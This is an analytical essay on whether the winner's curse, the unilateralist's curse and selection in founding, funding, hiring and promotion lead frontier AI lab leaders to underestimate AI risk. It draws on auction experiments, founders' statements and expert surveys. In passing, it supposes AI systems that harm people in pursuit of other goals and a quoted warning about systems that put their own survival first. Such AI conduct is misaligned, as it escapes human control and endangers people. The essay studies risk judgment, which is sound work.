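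More experience may not help much. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), an earlier version of the theory, argues that these biases hinder learning. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* adds that people give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate, so their overconfidence in the final estimate tends to grow as they gather data.

Jehiel (2018), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, describes a related error among investors who learn from past projects. An investor with a lukewarm impression of a project looks up earlier projects that gave the same impression and finds that they did rather well. But the record includes only projects that someone carried out, often because another investor had a better impression of them. Projects that nobody backed left no returns to look up. The investor therefore overestimates likely returns and invests too often.

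The standard correction is to distrust impressive estimates in proportion to how noisy they are. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which moves each estimate towards what is typical of comparable cases. *Perceiving Prospects Properly* concludes that the best way to perceive options is biased, because perception that is right on average overvalues whichever option is chosen. An oil company can adjust its estimate for a new field towards the average of a thousand old ones, but comparable cases are hard to find for catastrophe from AI because there is no record of earlier superintelligences.

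### The winner's curse

Oil companies were the first to notice the problem. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why the industry earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts' estimate of the oil. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so it finds less oil than it expected even if the estimates are right on average. It may lose money or just make less than it planned.

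In an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners typically overpaid even though the group as a whole underestimated the value. Similarly, the most optimistic people could underestimate the danger of AI even if informed people generally exaggerate it. If the true risk were 10% and informed people's estimates centred on 20%, the most optimistic tenth would still typically say about 4%.

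Samuelson and Bazerman also devised a game about a takeover. A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and will accept any bid above it. Most people reason that the company is worth $50 on average to the owners and $75 to them, so they bid between the two. But the owners accept a bid of $60 only if the company is worth less than $60 to them. Its average value to them is then $30, which makes it worth $45 to the buyer who paid $60. Every other bid also loses money on average, so the right answer is not to bid, but over 90% of participants made a bid.

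They overlooked the information in someone else's decision. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) supports this reading with data from three designs of the game, which can lead buyers to bid too high or too low. In one design, a buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals should bid 3.56 when the rational bid is 3.00, and real buyers bid even more. In another, the same oversight should lower the bid from 1.00 to 0.81, and real buyers bid even less. If plain optimism had caused the mistakes, buyers would not have bid too low in the second design. A founder makes a similar mistake by treating an open field as an opportunity without asking why other capable people left it open.

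Thaler reports that people rarely learn from experience to stop overbidding. When 69 students played the takeover game twenty times, with money at stake and feedback after each round, five of them learned to bid a dollar or less. In auctions run by the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents a round, when theory predicted a profit of $4.68. People in the larger groups bid higher, although they should have bid lower, since beating six people is stronger evidence of overestimation than beating two. Construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in a similar test. The experimenters suspected that the managers relied at work on rules of thumb that did not help them in the laboratory.

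Evidence from actual oil leases is more mixed. One study of 1,223 Gulf leases found that 62% were dry and that the average lease lost $192,128. Another, using a lower discount rate and other assumptions, found that the companies made a profit. But it also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less, and that Texaco should have cut its bids by a factor of nearly seven. The other six showed no sign of overbidding, so experienced firms sometimes avoid the winner's curse.

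### When one party can act for everybody

The winner of an auction bears the loss from their own mistake, but in other situations one party's mistake can harm everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. If nineteen decide that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits and one decides the opposite, that country sprays and cools the planet for all twenty.

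Their model has N parties, all of whom want only what is good for everyone. A project has a true value V\*, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Nobody knows V\*. Each party sees V\* plus an independent error, and acts if the total is above zero. When V\* is negative, a party acts wrongly if its error is large enough to make the project look good. Call the probability of this p. The probability that a party correctly holds back is 1 − p, the probability that all N hold back is (1 − p)^N, and so the probability that at least one acts wrongly is

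1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a project has V\* = −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as big as a typical misjudgment of it. A single party acts only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four parties, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. Beneficial projects are rarely missed in this way. If V\* is +1, all five parties would have to underestimate the project by more than 1 for none of them to act, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

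No one in the model is selfish or biased. The 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) treats optimism bias in its notes as a separate problem that would add to the curse. Real builders may have this bias too. Even if nobody is born with it, self-selection produces it by filling the pool of possible actors with people whose errors already lean towards optimism.

The model also applies to vetoes. If any one party can block a project, the most pessimistic party decides, and too few good projects go ahead. A pause in AI development that every lab had to approve would combine veto power with the ability to act alone, since the lab with the lowest risk estimate could block the pause and keep building.

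### Higher thresholds, votes and conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. Someone who wants to act for the common good, and could do so alone, should become less likely to act, enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same.

One way to follow the principle is to require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting. A party's choice makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so it should ask what the project is worth if everyone else has judged it not worth doing. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for projects whose true values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, with errors of the same size. If only one party can act, it should do so on any estimate above zero. If two parties can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, for an estimate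 above 1. In the earlier example with V\* = −1, a party with a threshold of 1 acts only if its error is above +2. The chance that any of four parties acts wrongly then drops from about 50% to 9%. However, a good project with V\* = +1 goes ahead 94% of the time instead of almost always.

The parties can use this rule without talking to each other or trusting each other to keep a promise. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if the parties are identical and cannot communicate, the best shared rule is also a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. The proof assumes that they all value each outcome the same, so it gives a party like Ben, who minds catastrophe much less than Cora does, no reason to hold back.

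Talking works better than private caution, though. In an example from the 2013 draft, each party sees a green or red light that is right 75% of the time. If there are five parties, harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, and the harm from one kind equals the benefit from the other, the best private rule is to act on a green light with a probability of only 43%.

| Rule for five parties | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
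|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on a green light | 76% | 99.9% |
| Everyone acts on 43% of green lights | 43% | 86% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 90% |

Private caution leads people to make fewer bad decisions mostly because they make fewer decisions of every kind. A vote does better than private caution on both kinds of project because it uses all five lights. Bostrom and colleagues give a real example of parties who stopped to confer. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled guidelines for resuming it.

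Bostrom and colleagues mostly imagine a vote among those able to carry out the project, but they notice that this leaves out people who never developed the means because they thought the project was a bad idea. Excluding them biases the vote towards those who liked the idea enough to prepare for it. The same self-selection would affect any agreement the frontier labs reached among themselves. In the log-odds example, if only the most optimistic tenth could build, their median estimate of the risk would be 2.1%, compared with 10% among all informed people. The labs could deliberate in good faith and still settle on a figure that most informed people would consider far too low.

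### How closely frontier AI matches the model

The model assumes that errors are independent, which is clearly wrong for AI. Lab leaders read the same papers, hire from one another and watch the same systems improve. If half the variance in their errors is common to all, the chance that at least one of five acts wrongly in the V\* = −1 example falls from 58% to about 41%. If they all make exactly the same error, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single leader.

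Shared errors also weaken the remedies. Voting helps because independent mistakes cancel out, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. The log-odds example also doesn't show whether the centre of informed opinion is right. If all informed people have missed the same danger, the central estimate of the risk will be too low, and the builders' estimates will be even lower.

Nobody can train a frontier model alone. A founder needs investors, chip suppliers and staff, any of whom might refuse. Suppose that each of five labs has to persuade one investor, who judges the project by the same standard as the founder and makes independent errors. A lab then goes ahead with a harmful project (V\* = −1) only if both the founder and the investor misjudge it, and the chance that at least one lab does so falls from 58% to 12%. But founders who are refused can ask someone else. If each lab can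 try ten investors, the chance rises back to 50%, so the need for money is a weak safeguard when there are many investors. Chips come from fewer suppliers than money does, so the need for them could in principle be a better safeguard, but only if suppliers judge the project rather than sell to anyone who can pay.

The right value of N depends on the question. When the question is whether anybody would start building something dangerous, N should include everyone who had a realistic chance of doing so, including the many people and companies that could have tried and did not. When it is whether one of the five leading labs will release a particular model, N is about five, but the labs' errors no longer centre on zero, because these labs are the ones that chose to try.

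Finally, the model assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, which many builders would reject. Cora, for example, already thinks AI is a bad project and builds only because of the rival, so a higher threshold for building AI wouldn't stop her. In her case, the error to worry about is misjudging the rival.

Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example from physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war came, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off the British bomb project. He had been right about the bomb, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

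### Whether people allow for the curse

If everyone adjusted properly for the curse, it would be of little concern. Thaler makes this point about auctions, where the winner's curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can calculate the adjustment. The auction experiments give them some support, but bidding for coins is very different from deciding on behalf of others.

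Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the second kind of decision in *It Only Takes One*. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, using invented scenarios for elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and games with money for members of the public. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information. People tended to act when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from an action that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so they acted too often. When only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high, this reluctance reduced the excess.

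In one of the games, a prize lies in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each player gets a private hint and the probability, between 51% and 100%, that it is right. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, rebuilt the game as a simulation for a Santa Fe Institute course, using rules fitted to Lewis and colleagues' data. In his version, the average player in a group of three insists on B when at least 76% confident, close to the best threshold of about 75%. In a group of fifty, the average player's threshold is 77%, but the best is about 97%. Players were therefore about as careful as they should have been in small groups but hardly adjusted for larger ones, much like the bidders in Kagel and Levin's auctions. A prize of a dollar instead of a cent raised the threshold by about four percentage points.

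These figures are second-hand approximations, but they are mildly reassuring about a world with five frontier labs. With a dollar at stake, a group of five would use a threshold of about 80%, close to the optimal 83%. If lab leaders behave like the players, and see themselves as a few people with great responsibility, the pure form of the curse may add only modestly to the danger. I expect this reassurance to weaken for two reasons. The belief that others will build it anyway relieves a person of sole responsibility, which is what made the players careful. The players also received their hints at random, whereas lab leaders got their positions partly because of what they already believed.

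### The record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own principle, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. In the 2013 draft, they concede that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. In the published version, they keep the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong.

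*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* develops this concession into a full reply. It adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov to the list of people who did good by acting alone. It argues that the pressure to conform is already too strong, since dissenters can lose funding, be sued or go to prison, and that a general rule of conformity would add to it. Where caution matters, as with weapons technology, the essay holds that people understand the dangers well and that misguided altruists are a minor problem. It concludes that opponents of a project should argue about its specific harms.

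Bostrom and colleagues have several answers. People may remember successes better than failures like that of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting and started a plague. The curse may also have done good by offsetting excessive deference. If so, it would do harm wherever that deference has faded, as they think it may have in science. Their most interesting answer, which appears only in the draft, is that humanity may have been lucky. A long run of wins would normally rule out luck, but not if the bets were connected. If every maverick was in effect betting that science and innovation would turn out well, history contains one large bet that succeeded rather than thousands of separate ones.

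The examples also differ from frontier AI in the consequences of failure. If Galileo had been wrong about the planets, other astronomers could have corrected him. Readers who commented on the essay argued that some inventions could now permanently decide humanity's fate. Another commenter replied that people in every age could have said the same.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the model but points out that institutions often protect against the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur with an idea that most people consider worthless is probably wrong, but society gains when many people try such ideas. The curse matters where such protection is missing, which Armstrong thinks is most likely with rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated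 activities and new technologies. He said that future AI would combine all three.

By that test, the chemist's optimism is harmless because somebody else will check the drug before patients take it. A frontier lab that judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as OpenAI does under its framework, has no equivalent of the later drug trials, so its optimism still affects the decision to release.

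## How founding, funding, hiring and career choice filter beliefs

People gain authority over frontier AI in several steps. They choose to work on AI, and then either start a company and raise money for it, or apply for a job, get it and win promotion. Some people drop out at each step. If those who worry about AI's risks drop out slightly more often each time, the people who end up in charge can be much less worried than the whole group that could have had the same careers.

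### Small losses that multiply

Suppose 1,000 worried and 1,000 unworried students could all go into AI, and at each of four stages, 60% of the worried and 80% of the unworried continue.

| Stage | Worried | Unworried | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could work in AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Study AI | 600 | 800 | 43% |
| Specialise in frontier models | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| Look for work at a frontier lab | 216 | 512 | 30% |
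| Apply | 130 | 410 | 24% |

Each stage multiplies the ratio of worried to unworried people by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After four stages the ratio is 0.75^4, or about 0.32, so the worried make up 24% of the applicants. Each stage alone has a small effect. The first lowers the worried share from 50% to 43%, a change a small survey could easily miss.

An employer can counter this filtering through hiring. If a lab is twice as likely to hire a worried applicant as an unworried one, the ratio of worried to unworried people doubles to 0.63, and the worried make up 39% of its hires. The lab can therefore favour worried applicants and still hire about three unworried people for every two worried ones. To hire equal numbers, it would have to favour the worried by more than three to one. If promotion then works like the earlier stages, the worried share falls from 39% of hires to 32% of senior staff.

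This arithmetic assumes every worried person has the same 60% chance at every stage, but people differ. Suppose half of the worried students are determined and have a 90% chance of continuing at each stage, while the other half are reluctant and have a 30% chance. The average at the first stage is still 60%, but 332 of the 1,000 now apply instead of 130, and they make up 45% of the applicants. All but four of the 332 are determined. Their determination might come from a high risk tolerance, like Ben's, or from Cora's belief that a rival will build AI anyway. A lab could therefore have plenty of worried staff who are unrepresentative of worried people in general.

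All these percentages are invented. To measure the real ones, researchers would have to record the risk estimates of a large group of students and follow them for years, including those who left AI. Surveys of people already in the field miss everyone who dropped out earlier.

### How companies come to think alike

Two theories, one from psychology and one from economics, explain why a company's members might come to resemble one another. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the first, the attraction-selection-attrition model, in 1987. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes it as a cycle in which an organisation attracts people who resemble its members, hires those who resemble them most, and loses those who turn out not to fit. In a frontier lab, the cycle could start with the founder's opinion of how dangerous AI is, and employees who never met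 the founder could end up sharing that opinion.

The evidence for the model is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Do People Make the Place?*, participants received job offers from two organisations and accepted the one they preferred. If like attracts like, the people who chose each organisation should have differed in personality. Of the needs the researchers measured, the two groups differed only in their need for achievement. Other research gives some direct support to the idea that an organisation's members become more alike over time, but only indirect support to the idea that founders have a lasting effect through this cycle. The experiment tested personality rather than belief, and believing that an employer's product might kill everyone is presumably a much stronger reason to turn down a job than an ordinary difference in temperament.

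*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) presents a formal economic model in which people sort into organizations by their beliefs. Suppose a lab director thinks a certain training method makes AI safe, and half of all researchers agree. Suppose also that those who agree are twice as likely to apply, because they expect the work to succeed, and that the director is twice as likely to hire an applicant who agrees, because she expects that person to make good decisions. Believers will then outnumber doubters four to one among her staff, even if she never intended to select for belief. She also decides which experiments the staff run, so they learn from the same results and their opinions move closer together.

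Van den Steen predicts that beliefs will be most alike among the employees who matter most to the firm. They will also be more alike in firms that are long established and successful, leave major decisions to their staff, and have a manager with firm convictions. Much of this fits the leading labs. He also shows that such a culture can survive turnover, since new employees go through the same sorting as the people they replace. He suggests that when a strong culture and good performance coincide, the performance may have produced the culture. A lab's staff may therefore agree that their methods are safe partly because the lab has done well so far, and outsiders could mistake this agreement for the independent judgment of hundreds of experts.

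These predictions come from a model, and testing them on frontier labs would require knowing what staff believed before they joined. The theory applies equally to a director who expects catastrophe. Such a director would attract and hire people who expect it too. Whether a lab leans towards confidence or worry therefore depends heavily on who starts it.

### What the founders said at the time

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, took the danger of AI seriously from the beginning. In an online comment shortly before the company started, he suggested a parent organisation that would back several teams trying to build AGI and drop those that made no progress. It would develop safety ideas in the background until one team made serious progress, then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him telling an interviewer that once AI roughly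 matched people, the chance of humanity dying out within a year was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". His plan helps explain how someone with that estimate could still want to build AGI. It relies on builders recognising serious progress and having enough time left to act on it.

OpenAI's founders left a fuller record, because many of their emails became public through Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Sam Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. It described much the same danger as Carlsmith later did, a machine that harms people in pursuit of some other goal. Altman thought humanity might not be able to survive the development of such a machine. He also called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but dismiss it as remote.

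In June 2015, Sam Altman told an interviewer that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, considers the remark at least partly a joke. According to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, Altman said in the same interview that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing it. The remark is too flippant to count as a risk estimate, but the rest of the interview strongly suggests that he had considered the danger.

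Altman had given his reason for building AI a few days earlier, in an email to Musk on 25 May. He had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. This is Cora's reasoning, and Altman gave it privately before OpenAI existed, so he did not make it up later to defend the company. But Musk was rich and known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his help, so he may have chosen the argument to suit Musk.

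Altman's blog post was about a machine that nobody could control, but Musk's emails were mostly about who would control it. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever later told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that they did not want a structure in which he could become the dictator. Starting a second lab is a sensible response to the fear that one company will rule, but it does little about the fear of an uncontrollable machine and may make that problem worse by adding a competitor. A person can therefore be very worried about AI and still found a lab, if the worry is mainly about who builds AGI first.

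Within a week of OpenAI's public announcement, a critic had made much the same objection. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) described a world that sent every household instructions for building an atomic bomb so that no country could monopolise the weapon, even though a small assembly mistake would set the bomb off. When Musk forwarded a message that cited the essay, Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman had also proposed, as a safeguard, bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The founders had considered the danger and thought they had an answer to the objection.

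There is much less to go on for Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, mentions in a note that seven OpenAI staff left in 2021 to start the company, partly over different views on safety. That is a brief explanation by outsiders, and it does not include what the seven thought the risk was or why they preferred a new lab to research elsewhere. Their departure does fit Schneider's model, in which people who no longer fit an organisation leave. Here the misfits went on to build a competitor, so worry may have left OpenAI without leaving the industry. (Whether Anthropic then made AI safer is a separate question.)

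When xAI launched in July 2023, Musk said he had founded it because pausing advanced AI, which he would do if he could, did not seem realistic. He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reports a talk in which he said that AGI looked set to happen and that one could "either be a spectator or a participant". He said that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome, and that he did not want one company to dominate.

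He used the same words in June 2025, when he described how fear of making *Terminator* real had slowed him down. He had already given this reason in 2023, so he is unlikely to have invented it later. The account of his reluctance is less convincing. He said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI until recent years, but in 2015 he had co-founded OpenAI, urged Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. His purpose also seems to have changed. In 2023 he wanted to take part in order to influence the outcome. At the launch of a new xAI model in July 2025, he said he wanted to be alive to see AI arrive even if it turned out badly, which has nothing to do with influence. He also called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying" at that event (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

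Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI. In a *Guardian* interview quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, he said that developers must program the beliefs and desires of the first AGIs correctly, because otherwise natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first. Neither this warning nor the aim in the company's name shows why he thought another company would help.

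At least one founder each of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had named extinction or something close to it as a real possibility. These founders were probably more worried than most AI researchers of their day. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI's timing and risks to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs what is now Meta, was more optimistic, and in 2016 he called fears of AI as a huge danger far-fetched. Overall, the founders' statements give little support to the idea that only people with low risk estimates start frontier labs. They fit better with the idea that worried people also start labs if they believe that AI is inevitable and that they would handle it better than others.

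### The people who declined

Researchers would need to compare founders with people who were equally worried and equally able to start a lab but chose not to, to confirm that such a filter exists. Suppose nine in ten worried founders thought AI was inevitable. If nine in ten of the people who chose not to start a lab thought so too, the belief had no effect on who founded one. If only three in ten did, it probably had a large effect.

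Almost nothing is known about the people who chose not to found a frontier AI lab when they could have. Yudkowsky and Soares assert that those who understood the threat did not start AI companies, but they name nobody who had the chance and turned it down. Many people who never founded a lab could not have raised the money, so their not founding one is no evidence of what they believed. A few public critics are a poor substitute for the people who declined, since someone who decided against founding a lab in 2015 and went into another business would have had no reason to announce it.

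Founders' later explanations need checking against what they said at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that researchers now often cite competition with China, which was not the reason given when OpenAI began.

### What investors rewarded

Some early money went to AI companies because the investor was worried about AI, although investors might be expected to prefer confident founders to those who warn that their product could end the world. Fortune (2017) reported that fear of AI turning against its creators drove Musk to invest in DeepMind and was behind much of his support for OpenAI.

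Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue, and that the funders may have believed this more sincerely than the executive did. If they are right, the funding stage favoured people who talked about the danger, whether or not they believed in it. In the four-stage example, the final share of worried people would rise from 24% to 36% if one stage were reversed, so that 80% of the worried and 60% of the unworried continued.

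This early preference probably weakened as labs grew. Musk told Brockman that a commitment of $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. A few frightened donors can support a small laboratory, but larger sums must come from people who want a return. 80,000 Hours expects the resulting commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike. No one knows how many worried founders failed to raise money at this later stage, because investors seldom publish the proposals they reject or their reasons.

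### Who applies

Engineers and researchers who worry about AI can find plenty of advice on whether to join a lab. The guide from 80,000 Hours calls the decision complicated. It recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security, arguing that they can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. It advises against most other jobs, including building more capable models, marketing and fundraising, unless readers trust the company's leadership enough to want the company to succeed.

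A worried reader who follows this advice may well join a lab, but probably in the safety team. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people favours worried applicants two to one in hiring, and as a result 390 of its staff are worried. If 190 of them work in a safety team of 200, the other 800 employees include 200 worried people, or 25%. That is almost the same share as among the applicants, so the lab's preference for worried people would have hardly changed the make-up of the teams that build and sell the models.

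The guide lists many things that might deter a worried applicant. The work might speed up the development of dangerous systems, and colleagues might lead a recruit to take the risks less seriously for social reasons rather than good ones. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. People who worry about AI also have more alternatives than before, such as the UK AI Security Institute or nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities. An unworried engineer has less reason to be deterred by the first two problems or to look for such alternatives.

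Some advisers are more discouraging. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no lab has a workable way to align AI smarter than humans, that one more researcher would make little difference, and that a researcher who did find something important might have to keep it inside the company. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that 80,000 Hours revised its guide because events since June 2023 had made it more concerned about people working for these companies. If readers act on such warnings, labs lose applicants who take the danger seriously. But there are no figures on how many people stayed away because of the advice, or how many joined because the guide reassured them that a safety job could do good.

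The guide also considers whether the belief that others will build AI anyway justifies taking a job at a lab. On this argument, if a worried engineer refuses an offer, the lab will hire someone else and nothing will change. 80,000 Hours thinks the argument is weak. A lab usually makes an offer because it thinks the candidate will do the job better than the next person on its list, and high salaries and rapid hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. An engineer who accepts therefore probably increases how much work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if somebody else would.

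One anonymous person quoted in the guide took the opposite view. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so this person argued that one more AI capabilities researcher would add only about 1/6,000 to the field, and that the experience might prepare that researcher to lead an important area of safety research. 80,000 Hours does not reject this argument entirely but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions. Among equally worried engineers, those who find the argument convincing are more likely to apply. Labs may therefore end up with worried people who think their own contribution to the danger is small, much as founders may be worried people who think their own lab is safer.

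### Whom labs hire and promote

Labs have tried to attract particular kinds of people from the start. When OpenAI was preparing its announcement in November 2015, Brockman wrote that the message most needed to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". In a draft, OpenAI told recruits that its pay was low compared with other offers and that it hoped its goal and structure would matter more to them. 80,000 Hours now warns that high pay stops some people from leaving when they think they should.

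People who give up a higher salary for a mission probably believe in that mission. They need not believe that AI is safe. OpenAI, for example, presented itself as the careful alternative to Google. Legg tested for a similar outlook by raising AGI and its risks to see how people reacted. He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. If he did the same with job candidates, DeepMind would have favoured those who took AGI seriously, and might have hired more people who worried about it than ordinary hiring would have.

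Some jobs may require a higher tolerance for risk. In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed comfort with "quick and morally ambiguous decision making" among the qualities that suit people to certain roles at a leading lab. A hiring manager who looks for this quality could reject cautious candidates without asking for their views on catastrophic risk. Reluctance to act before the evidence is clear would count against a candidate for a fast-moving job, although it might be useful when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

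80,000 Hours has also heard of companies that suggested other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. It gives no numbers on how common this is. A lab that does this can hire a worried applicant without increasing the number of people who work on those risks. In its guide, 80,000 Hours also advises readers to treat what employees say about their company with caution. It says most are honest but "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". This is a judgment by experienced advisers, not a measurement, but it is close to what Van den Steen's model predicts.

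The best way to test whether a lab's hiring favours optimists would be to record applicants' risk estimates and compare the applicants it hired with those it rejected. No such comparison is public. If few of a lab's staff are worried about AI risk, the lab may have rejected worried applicants, or worried people may have declined its offers or never applied, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

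Evidence on promotion is just as thin. 80,000 Hours warns that some ways of speaking up about harmful work could hurt an employee's chances of advancement, and advises people to be selective about which issues they raise. It also thinks criticism carries more weight from a high performer. A worried employee therefore has a reason to stay quiet until promoted, which could take years. Managers who promote people they expect to make good decisions would also tend to choose those who agree with them, which is why Van den Steen expects beliefs to be most uniform near the top. Departures can have the same effect. For example, thezvi writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that xAI's former safety team left.

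The beliefs of ordinary staff can occasionally matter as much as those of executives. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. They may have acted out of loyalty, concern for their shares or distrust of the board, and their views on catastrophe may have had little influence. But the board, despite its formal authority over the company, could not enforce its decision against the opposition of the people the company had hired.

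## How practitioners in other hazardous fields judge their own risks

Frontier labs have not published what their rejected applicants thought about the danger of AI, but surveys about older technologies are a partial substitute. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked people who work with radiation, chemicals and new materials how dangerous they think these things are. In most of these surveys, people who develop a technology, or work for the industry that sells it, see less risk in it than people who study its harms or regulate it. The difference is usually modest, and its causes are harder to establish than its size.

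### People who make nanomaterials and people who test them

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at the scale of single atoms and molecules. Particles this small react more readily than the same substance in bulk and can pass through cell walls, so they may affect the body differently. In *Scientists versus Regulators*, Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014) surveyed 404 American and Canadian experts on nanomaterials. Some developed the materials, some studied their effects on health and the environment, and some assessed or regulated them for the government. One question was whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh its risks.

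| Answer | Developers (180) | Health and safety scientists (121) | Regulators (103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Benefits somewhat or greatly outweigh risks | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |

Most people in every group thought the benefits would be larger. The developers were the most enthusiastic and the least likely to answer that they did not know, although health effects were not their specialty. (Only 16% of the developers contacted took part, compared with about a third of the others, so those who answered may not be typical.)

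Someone who thinks the benefits greatly outweigh the risks may simply expect very large benefits. Beaudrie and colleagues therefore also had people rate the risk alone in 14 situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics or in a factory's air emissions. Developers again saw the least risk and regulators the most, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8 of the 14. On an index that combined all 14, the two groups were 0.46 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen regulator would see more risk than a randomly chosen developer about 65% of the time.

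A person's group accounted for about 4% of the variation in the index, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.2. In the earlier example, informed people's estimates of AI risk centred on 10%. If the correlation between optimism and inclination to build were only 0.2, the tenth of them most inclined to build would typically estimate the risk at 7.3%. Selection this weak would make builders slightly more hopeful than other informed people, but it could not produce a group of extreme optimists.

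The differences between the groups lost statistical significance once Beaudrie and colleagues controlled for gender, education, year of degree, field and employer. They conclude that individual attitudes explain the ratings better than group membership does. This is weaker evidence against selection than it seems. Field comes close to defining the groups, since 85% of the developers worked only in the physical sciences, compared with 14% of the health scientists and 6% of the regulators. And if people who are relaxed about technology tend to become developers, an analysis that adjusts for attitude removes part of the effect of selection.

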